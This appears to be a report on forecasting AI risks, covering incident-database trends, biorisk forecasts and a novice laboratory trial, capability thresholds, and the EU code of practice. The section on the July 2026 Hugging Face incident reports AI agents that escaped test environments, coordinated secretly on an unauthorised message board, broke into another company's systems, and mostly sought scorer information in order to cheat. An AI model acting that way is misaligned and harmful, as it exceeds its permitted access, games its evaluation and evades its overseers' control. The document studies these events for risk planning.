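Another way to compare risks is to extend the trend in past harms. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases, mostly from news reports, in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Participants in a forecasting hackathon fitted a curve to its yearly totals, assuming that the expected number grows by a constant factor each year and that this factor changed around 2021. They projected that the yearly number of recorded incidents would grow sixfold to elevenfold by 2030, or 43% to 62% a year for five years. They expected misuse, misinformation and system failures to grow fastest.

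The team tested the method by predicting the totals for 2022 to 2024 from earlier data. The method did much better than a simple average of recent years in 2024, when incidents surged, but it didn't beat that average every time. Three years is a short test period. The team also used the errors from those years to set the width of its prediction ranges, so it can't use the same years to check whether the ranges are reliable.

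Changes in reporting are a bigger problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If 70% of incidents passed each step, the database would contain 12% of them. If that rate rose to 80%, the database would contain 26%, and the count would more than double without any increase in harm.

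Some incidents pass these steps far more easily than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases contain too many cases involving large, English-speaking companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that a single prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident, and that such collections typically reflect how people report incidents more than which incidents happen. It is also unclear whether the trend is exaggerated. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention brings in more reports, but failures that have become routine attract fewer, and the second effect is probably much larger.

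A projection of recorded incidents could still help an office decide how many people it needs to process reports. It is a poor way to rank risks, because a chatbot's bad advice and an attack on a hospital each count as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that other safety-critical fields already forecast incidents routinely. Such forecasts are easier when instruments record events automatically, as river gauges do, than when records depend on press coverage.

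### An attack that no one had listed

A panel can rate only the risks it is asked about, and only on the scale it is given. The 24 domains included the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale had no category for harm to those systems. The researchers left the resulting low ratings out of their main charts and warned that the ratings do not mean the issue is unimportant.

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents were running with reduced safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by three outside researchers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the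 agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of them apart, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Cotra (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of those 700 were looking for information about the test's automated scorer that would help them cheat.

The Delphi panel's list covered the parts of this event separately, with hacking under dangerous capabilities, cheating at a task under AI misalignment, and collusion between AI systems under multi-agent risks. One panellist worried about agents that would coordinate and exploit weaknesses faster than humans could intervene. But the panellists were not asked how likely all these parts were to occur together, or how likely an attack was to start in a developer's own tests.

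A brief search of public forecasting sites found no question written before July 2026 about an AI system escaping from a test and attacking another company, but the search was too short to establish that none existed. A question written afterwards on Metaculus, one such site, is about whether the agents also took the files that make up OpenAI's models. Fourteen forecasters put the chance that this will be confirmed before 2027 at 7%.

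Forecasters would have had no good reference class for such a question. A writer at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, knew of no earlier publicly confirmed case of a leading AI model breaking into another organisation's live systems by itself. Seven months earlier, an agent had broken into a system during a laboratory test at the security company Xbow after staff forgot to switch on safeguards. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Xbow described this only after the Hugging Face attack. If companies reported such near misses promptly, forecasters could start to estimate how often they happen.

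The agents' hacking ability was less surprising. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that test results and expert assessments had already shown that leading models could probably carry out such an attack, though its details would have been hard to predict. By March 2026, the security company Irregular had published *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, which investigates whether agents might decide to attack without being told to. Even so, the scale of the agents' cooperation surprised Cotra, who had expected a few agents that had escaped separately.

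A better public forecast might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI already had stronger evidence than anything available to outside forecasters. In the preceding weeks, it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

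### Preparing for threats missing from the list

In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere advises against relying too much on a named list of threats because of surprises like these. He recommends investing in rapid response as well as prevention. Acting on a list can also make it out of date, because an attacker who finds strong defences against biological weapons may choose another method. This argument is good for deliberate attacks but applies less to accidents.

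Sempere also suggests that donors promise money in advance and release it when a trusted forecast reaches a set level. For example, a donor might promise $100 million in case an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage, and pay once the forecast probability reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. Donors who consider such an attack impossible could still make the promise, since they would expect never to pay. At a 5% trigger, however, about 19 in 20 alarms would be false even with perfectly calibrated forecasts. It would be sensible to release only enough money for preparations at that point, as the UN did on the Jamuna. Organisations due to receive the money would also have a reason to push the forecast up, and donors would still have to specify which event the trigger covers.

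Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments plan around what they must be able to do in a crisis instead of around the most likely threats. They point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms. Whether or not an AI model is likely to copy itself to rented computers, a planner can usefully ask who would notice if it did, which agency would take charge and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown.

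Their pilot covers loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they vary three yes-or-no features, which gives up to eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI system, and whether it acts without human approval. A planner who worked through an unintended attack by an autonomous system that only a few people could access would have considered a scenario close to the Hugging Face case without predicting it.

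For each response capability, the team then asks whether it would help, whether anything could replace it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and what harm using it would do. The team has rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the results mainly illustrate the method. It judged that 12 of the 13 would usually need advance preparation. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored well under most decision rules. But under a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis, cutting off access to the deployed AI system came first, meeting that standard in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions.

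This approach reduces the need for forecasts but doesn't remove it. Counting every scenario equally gives the most weight to the most common kind of scenario. Of 15 national planning scenarios that American officials once used for a similar exercise, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. A government that can't afford all 65 capabilities will still have to judge which scenarios deserve more weight. Mengesha and colleagues also leave open when to invest in a capability that only some futures would require, and planners would need a forecast or a trigger to decide that.

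## Forecasts of biological risk from language models, and a trial that tested them

The risk of a biological attack depends partly on how much language models help people who could not otherwise make a dangerous virus. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the risk. Nobody can yet check their forecasts of an epidemic, but researchers have since checked two of the beliefs behind such forecasts: how soon an AI model would match leading virologists on a written test, and how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

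### The risk under different assumptions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

Participants first estimated the annual probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do. One was that a test in the first quarter of 2026 would show an AI model matching a top team of virologists. The institute also asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and to estimate how much safeguards would lower the risk.

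| Assumption | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers to the questions about capabilities.

An AI model that enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus sounds much more dangerous than one that does well on a written test, yet the median forecast for it is slightly lower. The experts may have taken the test result as a sign of much wider abilities, or they may have answered each question without comparing it with the others. The exact figures therefore deserve less trust than the general finding that several different capabilities raised the median to four or five times the baseline.

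The first two figures also imply something about timing. A forecaster's overall probability should be an average of the risk with the test result and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is. If r is the chance of the result and x is the risk without it, then

0.3% = r × 1.5% + (1 − r) × x.

Since x cannot be negative, r can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Medians from a group need not satisfy this limit, but an individual who gave both figures would have to think that AI was unlikely to match the virologists by early 2026.

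### A test result that came years early

The test is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It has 322 questions about problems that arise in virology experiments, and 221 of them include an image. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions selected to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test.

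The forecasters predicted when AI would reach a higher standard, the score of the best of five teams of virologists. The median forecast in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* was after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio measured how well human teams did, they found that o3 had already reached the standard by April 2025, at least five years earlier than the median forecast. AI models had probably also met a second condition in the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in other fields too.

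Taken literally, the survey now implied a risk of 1.5% a year instead of 0.3%. But a forecaster who expects a result after 2030, and then has to imagine it in early 2026, will probably picture a world where AI has advanced unusually fast in every respect and might also be very helpful in a laboratory. When the result came, nobody had good evidence of such help. A conditional forecast can thus go out of date as soon as its condition is met, because people then know whether the other developments they associated with it have also happened.

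### What the safeguards would be worth

The experts considered two kinds of safeguard together. AI developers would keep the files of their leading models private and prevent jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Laws in major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

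If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, these measures would lower the median forecast of the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.85 percentage points. An epidemic counts only if it kills more than 100,000 people, so the measures would avoid at least 0.0085 × 100,000, or 850, expected deaths a year. If such epidemics killed a million people on average, the figure would be 8,500.

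If a government is willing to spend $5 million to prevent one death, preventing 850 deaths a year justifies spending up to $4.25 billion a year on the safeguards. This assumes AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. If the chance of that is only 10%, the expected benefit falls to 85 deaths prevented a year, worth $425 million, plus whatever the safeguards achieve in less extreme cases. The experts thought the same measures would also bring the risk close to the baseline in one such case, where AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

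Subtracting one median from another is only a rough guide to the size of the reduction, because the expert in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of the other. Three invented experts could produce the same medians as the survey:

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 0.1% | 1.15 points |
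| Expert C | 5% | 4.8% | 0.2 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.2 points |

The medians differ by 0.85 points, but the median reduction is 0.2 points and the mean reduction is 0.48. To estimate expected deaths, an analyst would normally use the mean reduction, which requires each person's pair of answers and can't be calculated from the two medians. The difference between medians can also understate the mean reduction, so the true mean could be more than 0.85 points.

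The forecast also does not prove that the safeguards would cause the fall. Some experts may have imagined that countries with strict DNA screening would also have better disease surveillance and more careful laboratories, which would reduce the risk even if the screening did nothing. Others may have tried to estimate the effect of the safeguards alone, but their estimates are still opinions, and would be wrong if attackers found an easy way around the safeguards. Tests of the safeguards would be better evidence. For example, investigators could place suspicious orders with DNA companies and count how many the companies refuse.

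The 0.4% figure also doesn't show which measure to fund first, because it describes the whole package. A government with a limited budget could choose the cheaper of keeping model files private and screening DNA orders if each would achieve most of the reduction in risk alone, but it would need both if an attacker could get around either one separately.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

While the institute was publishing these forecasts, Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI's abilities in biology, ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps beginners with practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial ran from June to August 2025, and that 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions. An earlier test in a real laboratory, *Measuring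 skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot with no more than ten participants.

The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

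The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. For safety, the trial used a virus that cannot multiply by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
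| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed all three core tasks with the internet alone, and four did so with language models. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, the expected completion rates would have been 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the language-model group, or one or two people in each. The actual numbers were higher, probably because the most able participants did well at everything. One more or one fewer such person in either group would have changed the result noticeably.

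The trial was too small to measure AI's effect precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% in the two groups. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the effect of language models could be anything from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

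Smaller steps give more information because more people complete them. The language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 such steps, and it grew cells successfully about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had committed to in advance. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

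### How the forecasters did

Before the results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare these forecasts of the core tasks with what happened:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
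|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts (median) | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters' error about the language-model group was too large to be explained by chance. With four successes among 77 people, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 13%. The overall forecast of 27% is far above this range, and even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% is above it. For the internet group, the interval is about 2% to 15%, so the overall forecast of 12% could have been right.

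The forecasters were less clearly wrong about how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances of success. Their median forecasts imply that language models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's confidence interval. They may have overestimated both beginners' general ability and how much AI would help them.

Superforecasters predicted both success rates best and virologists did worst, perhaps because the virologists found it hard to remember how difficult the work is for a beginner. But the virologists came closer on how much AI would help. Their medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it imply that AI would make success 1.33 times as likely, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. The superforecasters expected AI to double the chance of success. A planner who cared mainly about the difference AI makes would have had some reason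 to prefer the virologists' forecasts, even though they were far too optimistic about beginners.

The groups were also small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters' answers, superforecasters came first, biosecurity experts second and virologists last in more than 75% of the samples. That order is therefore fairly likely, but it comes from a single trial, and a few different virologists could have changed it.

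The forecasts in the two surveys were wrong in opposite directions. Forecasters expected AI to match top virologists on a test at least five years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Raising every forecast of AI risk because AI keeps beating expectations would have made the second error worse. Forecasts of AI's test performance and of what people will achieve with it need different corrections.

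### Why test scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Part of the gap appears before anyone enters a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology tasks at a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with models scored 28% on the virology test, compared with 22% for experts. But the latest models score 55% to 61% on their own. Some of that difference may be because these models are newer, but novices also seem to leave much of a model's ability unused.

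They probably lose it because they cannot tell good answers from bad ones. Experts write the test questions and use the right technical terms, whereas a beginner may leave out an important detail, miss a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. Joe Torres, one of the trial's organisers, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

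The laboratory records support him. People with language models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and assembling DNA was the one task at which the language-model group did slightly worse. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice.

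Many people had expected a different obstacle, tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words. There is some evidence for this too, as participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because it shows how to do things. But growing cells depends heavily on such skill, and more than half of the beginners managed it even without AI. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, warns against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic laboratory skills.

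Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model find a problem. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues could test this only on that task, because too few people completed the harder ones.

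These explanations lead to different forecasts. If beginners fail mainly because they lack manual skill, better language models may change little, but if they fail mainly because the advice is wrong, the trial's result could soon be out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues show that a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but only another laboratory trial can show how much beginners benefit.

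The 2025 trial could overstate or understate the risk even from the models it tested. It made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate, simplified tasks. Real attackers would have to arrange all this themselves, often without attracting attention. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions, whereas an attacker could work for years. The trial also tested only beginners, so it did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who is better able to spot bad advice.

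### How the result changed estimates of the risk

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median was 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the earlier survey. The forecasters answered after o3 had matched the virologists, a result that experts in the earlier survey had associated with a risk of 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the surveys used different people and slightly different definitions, but the forecasters do not seem to have treated the test result as raising the risk fivefold.

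Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This change is small compared with the disagreement in the first round, when a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The gap narrowed in the second round, but this is weak evidence that the group is right because, as in the Delphi panel, the forecasters had seen one another's answers.

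The forecasters lowered their estimates of what beginners could do in a laboratory much more than their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. That is reasonable, because an outbreak also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one, on what trained people can do, and on accidents unrelated to AI. When they imagined a later trial in which beginners were five times as likely to succeed with language models (25%) as without (5%), their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

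How well the forecasters predicted the trial's results does not show which of their risk estimates to believe. Those who predicted best gave somewhat lower risks, but the difference was small, and predicting how students will do in a laboratory requires different knowledge from predicting whether someone will start an epidemic. Outcomes could not show which estimate is better in any realistic number of years either, because a forecaster who states 0.3% when the true risk is 0.2% adds only 0.000001 to her expected Brier score.

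### Repeating the trial and preparing safeguards

After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts imply slow progress, and they may be too low if wrong advice was the main obstacle, because the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues published their comparison with newer models. A repeat of the same size could detect a rise to 25% but could not distinguish 7% from the 5.2% of 2025, because one more success among 77 people adds 1.3 percentage points.

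Researchers do not appear to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models yet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study of non-experts that compares a pre-release model with the internet and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and got 527 usable teams. Researchers can clearly recruit far more people than Active Site did, although each would need space and supervision in a laboratory.

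In a piece published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's organisers proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether results on written tests still give a fair picture. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing some biology tests. He considers staffing a greater obstacle than money, since four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year. The trial was also slow. Developers released four leading models while it was running, and the full results came out six months after it ended.

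He therefore recommends that AI developers build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Recent filters for dangerous biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that waited for proof would have to delay its next model or run it without adequate protection. Building the filter early also gives engineers time to reduce false alarms, in which the model refuses a legitimate scientific question. The same reasoning supported making the swine flu vaccine in March 1976 before deciding whether to give it to anyone.

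Releasing a model while waiting for the next trial is reasonable only if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards. A company that runs the model on its own computers can do this within days of a worrying result. But it cannot take back model files that anyone can download, so it needs the evidence before releasing them. In that case, a forecast is most useful for judging whether the model might be dangerous enough to justify waiting for a trial.

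## Forecasts of when an AI model will cross a danger threshold

A safeguard, such as a filter for dangerous biological requests, may take months to build. To have it ready in time, a developer has to estimate when its models will become dangerous. Some AI developers have promised to make such forecasts, and a European code of practice now calls for them, but most company policies still rely mainly on testing each model.

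### When to start building

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build. Forecasters give a 10% chance that the developer's models will cross the capability threshold within 8 months, a 50% chance within 20 months and a 90% chance within 40 months. A planner who used the median date would wait 8 months to start building, and would have a 50% chance of finishing after the models had crossed the threshold.

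The best date depends on what it costs to be early or late. Let h be the monthly cost of maintaining a finished safeguard that no model needs yet, and d the monthly cost of holding back a finished model until its safeguard is ready. Let p be the probability that a model will have crossed the threshold by a given date. Being ready a month earlier saves d if a model has already crossed, and costs h if none has. It is worth doing when pd > (1 − p)h, or

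p > h/(h + d).

If h is $1 million and d is $9 million, the developer should be ready by month 8, when p reaches 10%. It should therefore have started four months ago, and should now start immediately. If it would release the model without waiting for the safeguard, d must include the expected harm to other people, which makes the best date earlier.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a certain precaution if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Most leading developers have published such commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists capability thresholds, the "if" part, among the elements they share.

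METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, shows how specific such a promise can be. A model crosses one threshold if it can solve hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and do so half the time. Before giving outsiders access to a model that can do this, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants advanced hacking help and monitor how people use the model.

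People who disagree about timing can still agree on an if-then commitment like this. An executive who doesn't expect the threshold before 2040 gives up little by accepting it. But the commitment covers only what to do when the model arrives, so the same executive has no reason to pay for a safeguard this year, and people will disagree about timing again when someone asks for a budget.

Some commitments depend on forecasts. In METR's template, the developer must protect its model files against most kinds of thief before it develops a model that crosses the hacking threshold. The developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to predict what the model will be able to do before training it.

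### Relying on tests and a safety buffer

Google DeepMind relies mainly on tests. The main thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. To leave a safety buffer, the company also sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

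The size of the buffer between the alert threshold and the dangerous level depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a score of 80 out of 100 on a hacking test marks the dangerous level. The developer tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguard, and scores rise by 4 points a month. A model could pass the alert threshold the day after a test, so up to nine months could go by before the safeguard is ready. In that time the score would rise by 36 points, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 44.

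If scores rise by 6 points a month instead, the model gets from 44 to 80 in six months and the safeguard is three months late. A developer that relies on tests therefore still has to forecast how fast scores will rise, just as the Thames planners had to forecast the sea level for the years it would take to build a barrier. Google DeepMind recognises this to some extent, and may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress seems too fast for the buffer.

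Other parts of the framework could use up the time that the buffer provides. The company may wait until a model reaches the critical level to decide which safeguards to use, because it can't always tell in advance which will be suitable. That is a fair reason when threats are unfamiliar, but engineers can't start building the safeguards until the company has chosen them. The company may also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure an easy way to dismiss a warning.

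Developers have used explicit forecasts too. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to forecast risks "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* included expert forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute compares with other companies' policies in *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), made forecasting part of a full assessment of a model's capabilities.

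### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives forecasts a more formal role. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

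Under the code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must define tiers based on what a model can do for each serious risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. At least one tier must be one that its models have not reached. Under Measure 1.1, the company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainty.

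The company may give either a range of dates or a probability distribution. If it writes "between one and four years" without a probability, nobody can score the estimate or use it in the calculation above. METR's template requires probabilities, with blanks for the dates by which the company sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding the tier, and for the chance of exceeding it within a stated number of months.

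Other measures affect how companies make and use these estimates. Measure 3.1 lists forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, among eight ways to gather information about a risk. These are examples, so a company can leave such forecasts out. Measure 4.1 requires companies to add a safety margin to their risk assessments to allow for later improvements in a model and for how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that has repeatedly been surprised by its own models should therefore leave a wider margin.

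Measure 4.2 can require a company to act on a forecast. If the company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it must take measures to keep the risk acceptable before it goes ahead with the model. The code doesn't define "soon". It would make sense to count any date before the company could finish the necessary safeguard, because only a later date would leave it time to wait.

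The EU's AI Office could use the estimates to build a forecasting record. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, explain any changes, and give the office an unredacted copy within five working days of confirming an update. The independent experts who chaired the drafting expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies each made estimates for four risks, the office would have 40 forecasts a year to check. But the chairs worried that the office lacked the staff to follow developments at the leading AI companies, and called for a dedicated unit to do so.

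The public will probably see much less. Companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only when this helps to reduce risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public framework for the European code and a Californian law. A brief search, which did not cover every company's framework, found no published estimate of when a company expected to reach its next tier.

### Why companies might shade their estimates

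A company has reasons to give a later date than it believes. An early date prompts questions from regulators and makes it harder to put off buying safeguards. The company can also face pressure to give an earlier date, because expecting its models to improve quickly may impress investors.

Scoring the estimates would discourage both. A company that believes it has a 40% chance of exceeding a tier within a year but reports 10% adds (0.4 − 0.1)², or 0.09, to its expected Brier score. This is a large penalty for a forecaster who cares about accuracy, but it doesn't affect a company if nobody scores its estimates.

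Scoring a company's forecasts has limits because the company influences the outcome. It decides when to train its next model and how hard to look for dangerous abilities. A company that predicted no dangerous model before 2028 could make the prediction appear correct by testing carelessly in 2027. Outside testers should therefore help decide when a model has crossed a danger threshold.

The code allows companies to use forecasts made jointly with other developers. Pooling reduces the influence of any single company, but not of a bias that they share. Suppose five companies estimate how many months it will take them to exceed the same tier:

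| Company | Honest estimate | Only A adds six months | All add six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| C | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| D | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| E | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Median | 18 | 18 | 24 |

The median doesn't change if only company A shades its estimate, but it moves by the full six months if all the companies do. Pooling could make widespread shading more likely if it hides who gave which answer. The AI Office could solve this by using the median while keeping each company's estimate sealed, then publishing the individual estimates once the outcome is known.

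The median of the honest forecasts is also six months too late for company A, which is closest to the threshold. The code covers each company's own models, so A should use the pool to check its estimate rather than replace it. Hospitals and power companies, however, need to know when any company will first have a dangerous model. If each of five companies independently had a 20% chance of exceeding the tier within a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

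Companies that signed the code meet the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, which could organise joint forecasts. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the taskforce's meeting of 17 July 2026 and does not mention such forecasts. Participants discussed clauses that let a company develop more capable models when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The clauses make a company's behaviour harder to forecast, because its response to a threshold can depend on what its competitors do.

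### Six months from High to Critical

OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical, are a recent test of lead time. In its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, the company promised not to deploy very capable models until it had built safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, notes that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

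On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity at launch for the first time, with GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical, and on 1 September it named Astra as its first model at that level. The first warning of a Critical model came six months after the first High model, so a year-long safeguard project begun in February would have been only half finished by then.

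OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that engineers were still moving research into environments better isolated from the internet, and that a significant number of Astra training runs and tests had to wait until the move was finished. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned run of that kind. It extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools such as web access. It estimated that monitoring across its training and testing added about 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored.

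In the terms of the earlier calculation, OpenAI finished its safeguards late and incurred d, the loss from delay. An earlier forecast might have reduced that loss, but the company was also responding to the July attack on Hugging Face, so the Critical threshold didn't cause all of the delay. The pauses show that a company can limit the damage from a late warning by stopping its own work, whereas flood planners can't stop a river. Stopping doesn't help if other developers are about to reach the same level.

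The deadline for safeguards may also be much earlier than the planned release. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, when at least one of the models involved was not yet available to the public. For cyber risks, a forecaster should estimate when a developer will first run a dangerous model on its own computers, because the safeguards that isolate it have to be ready by then.

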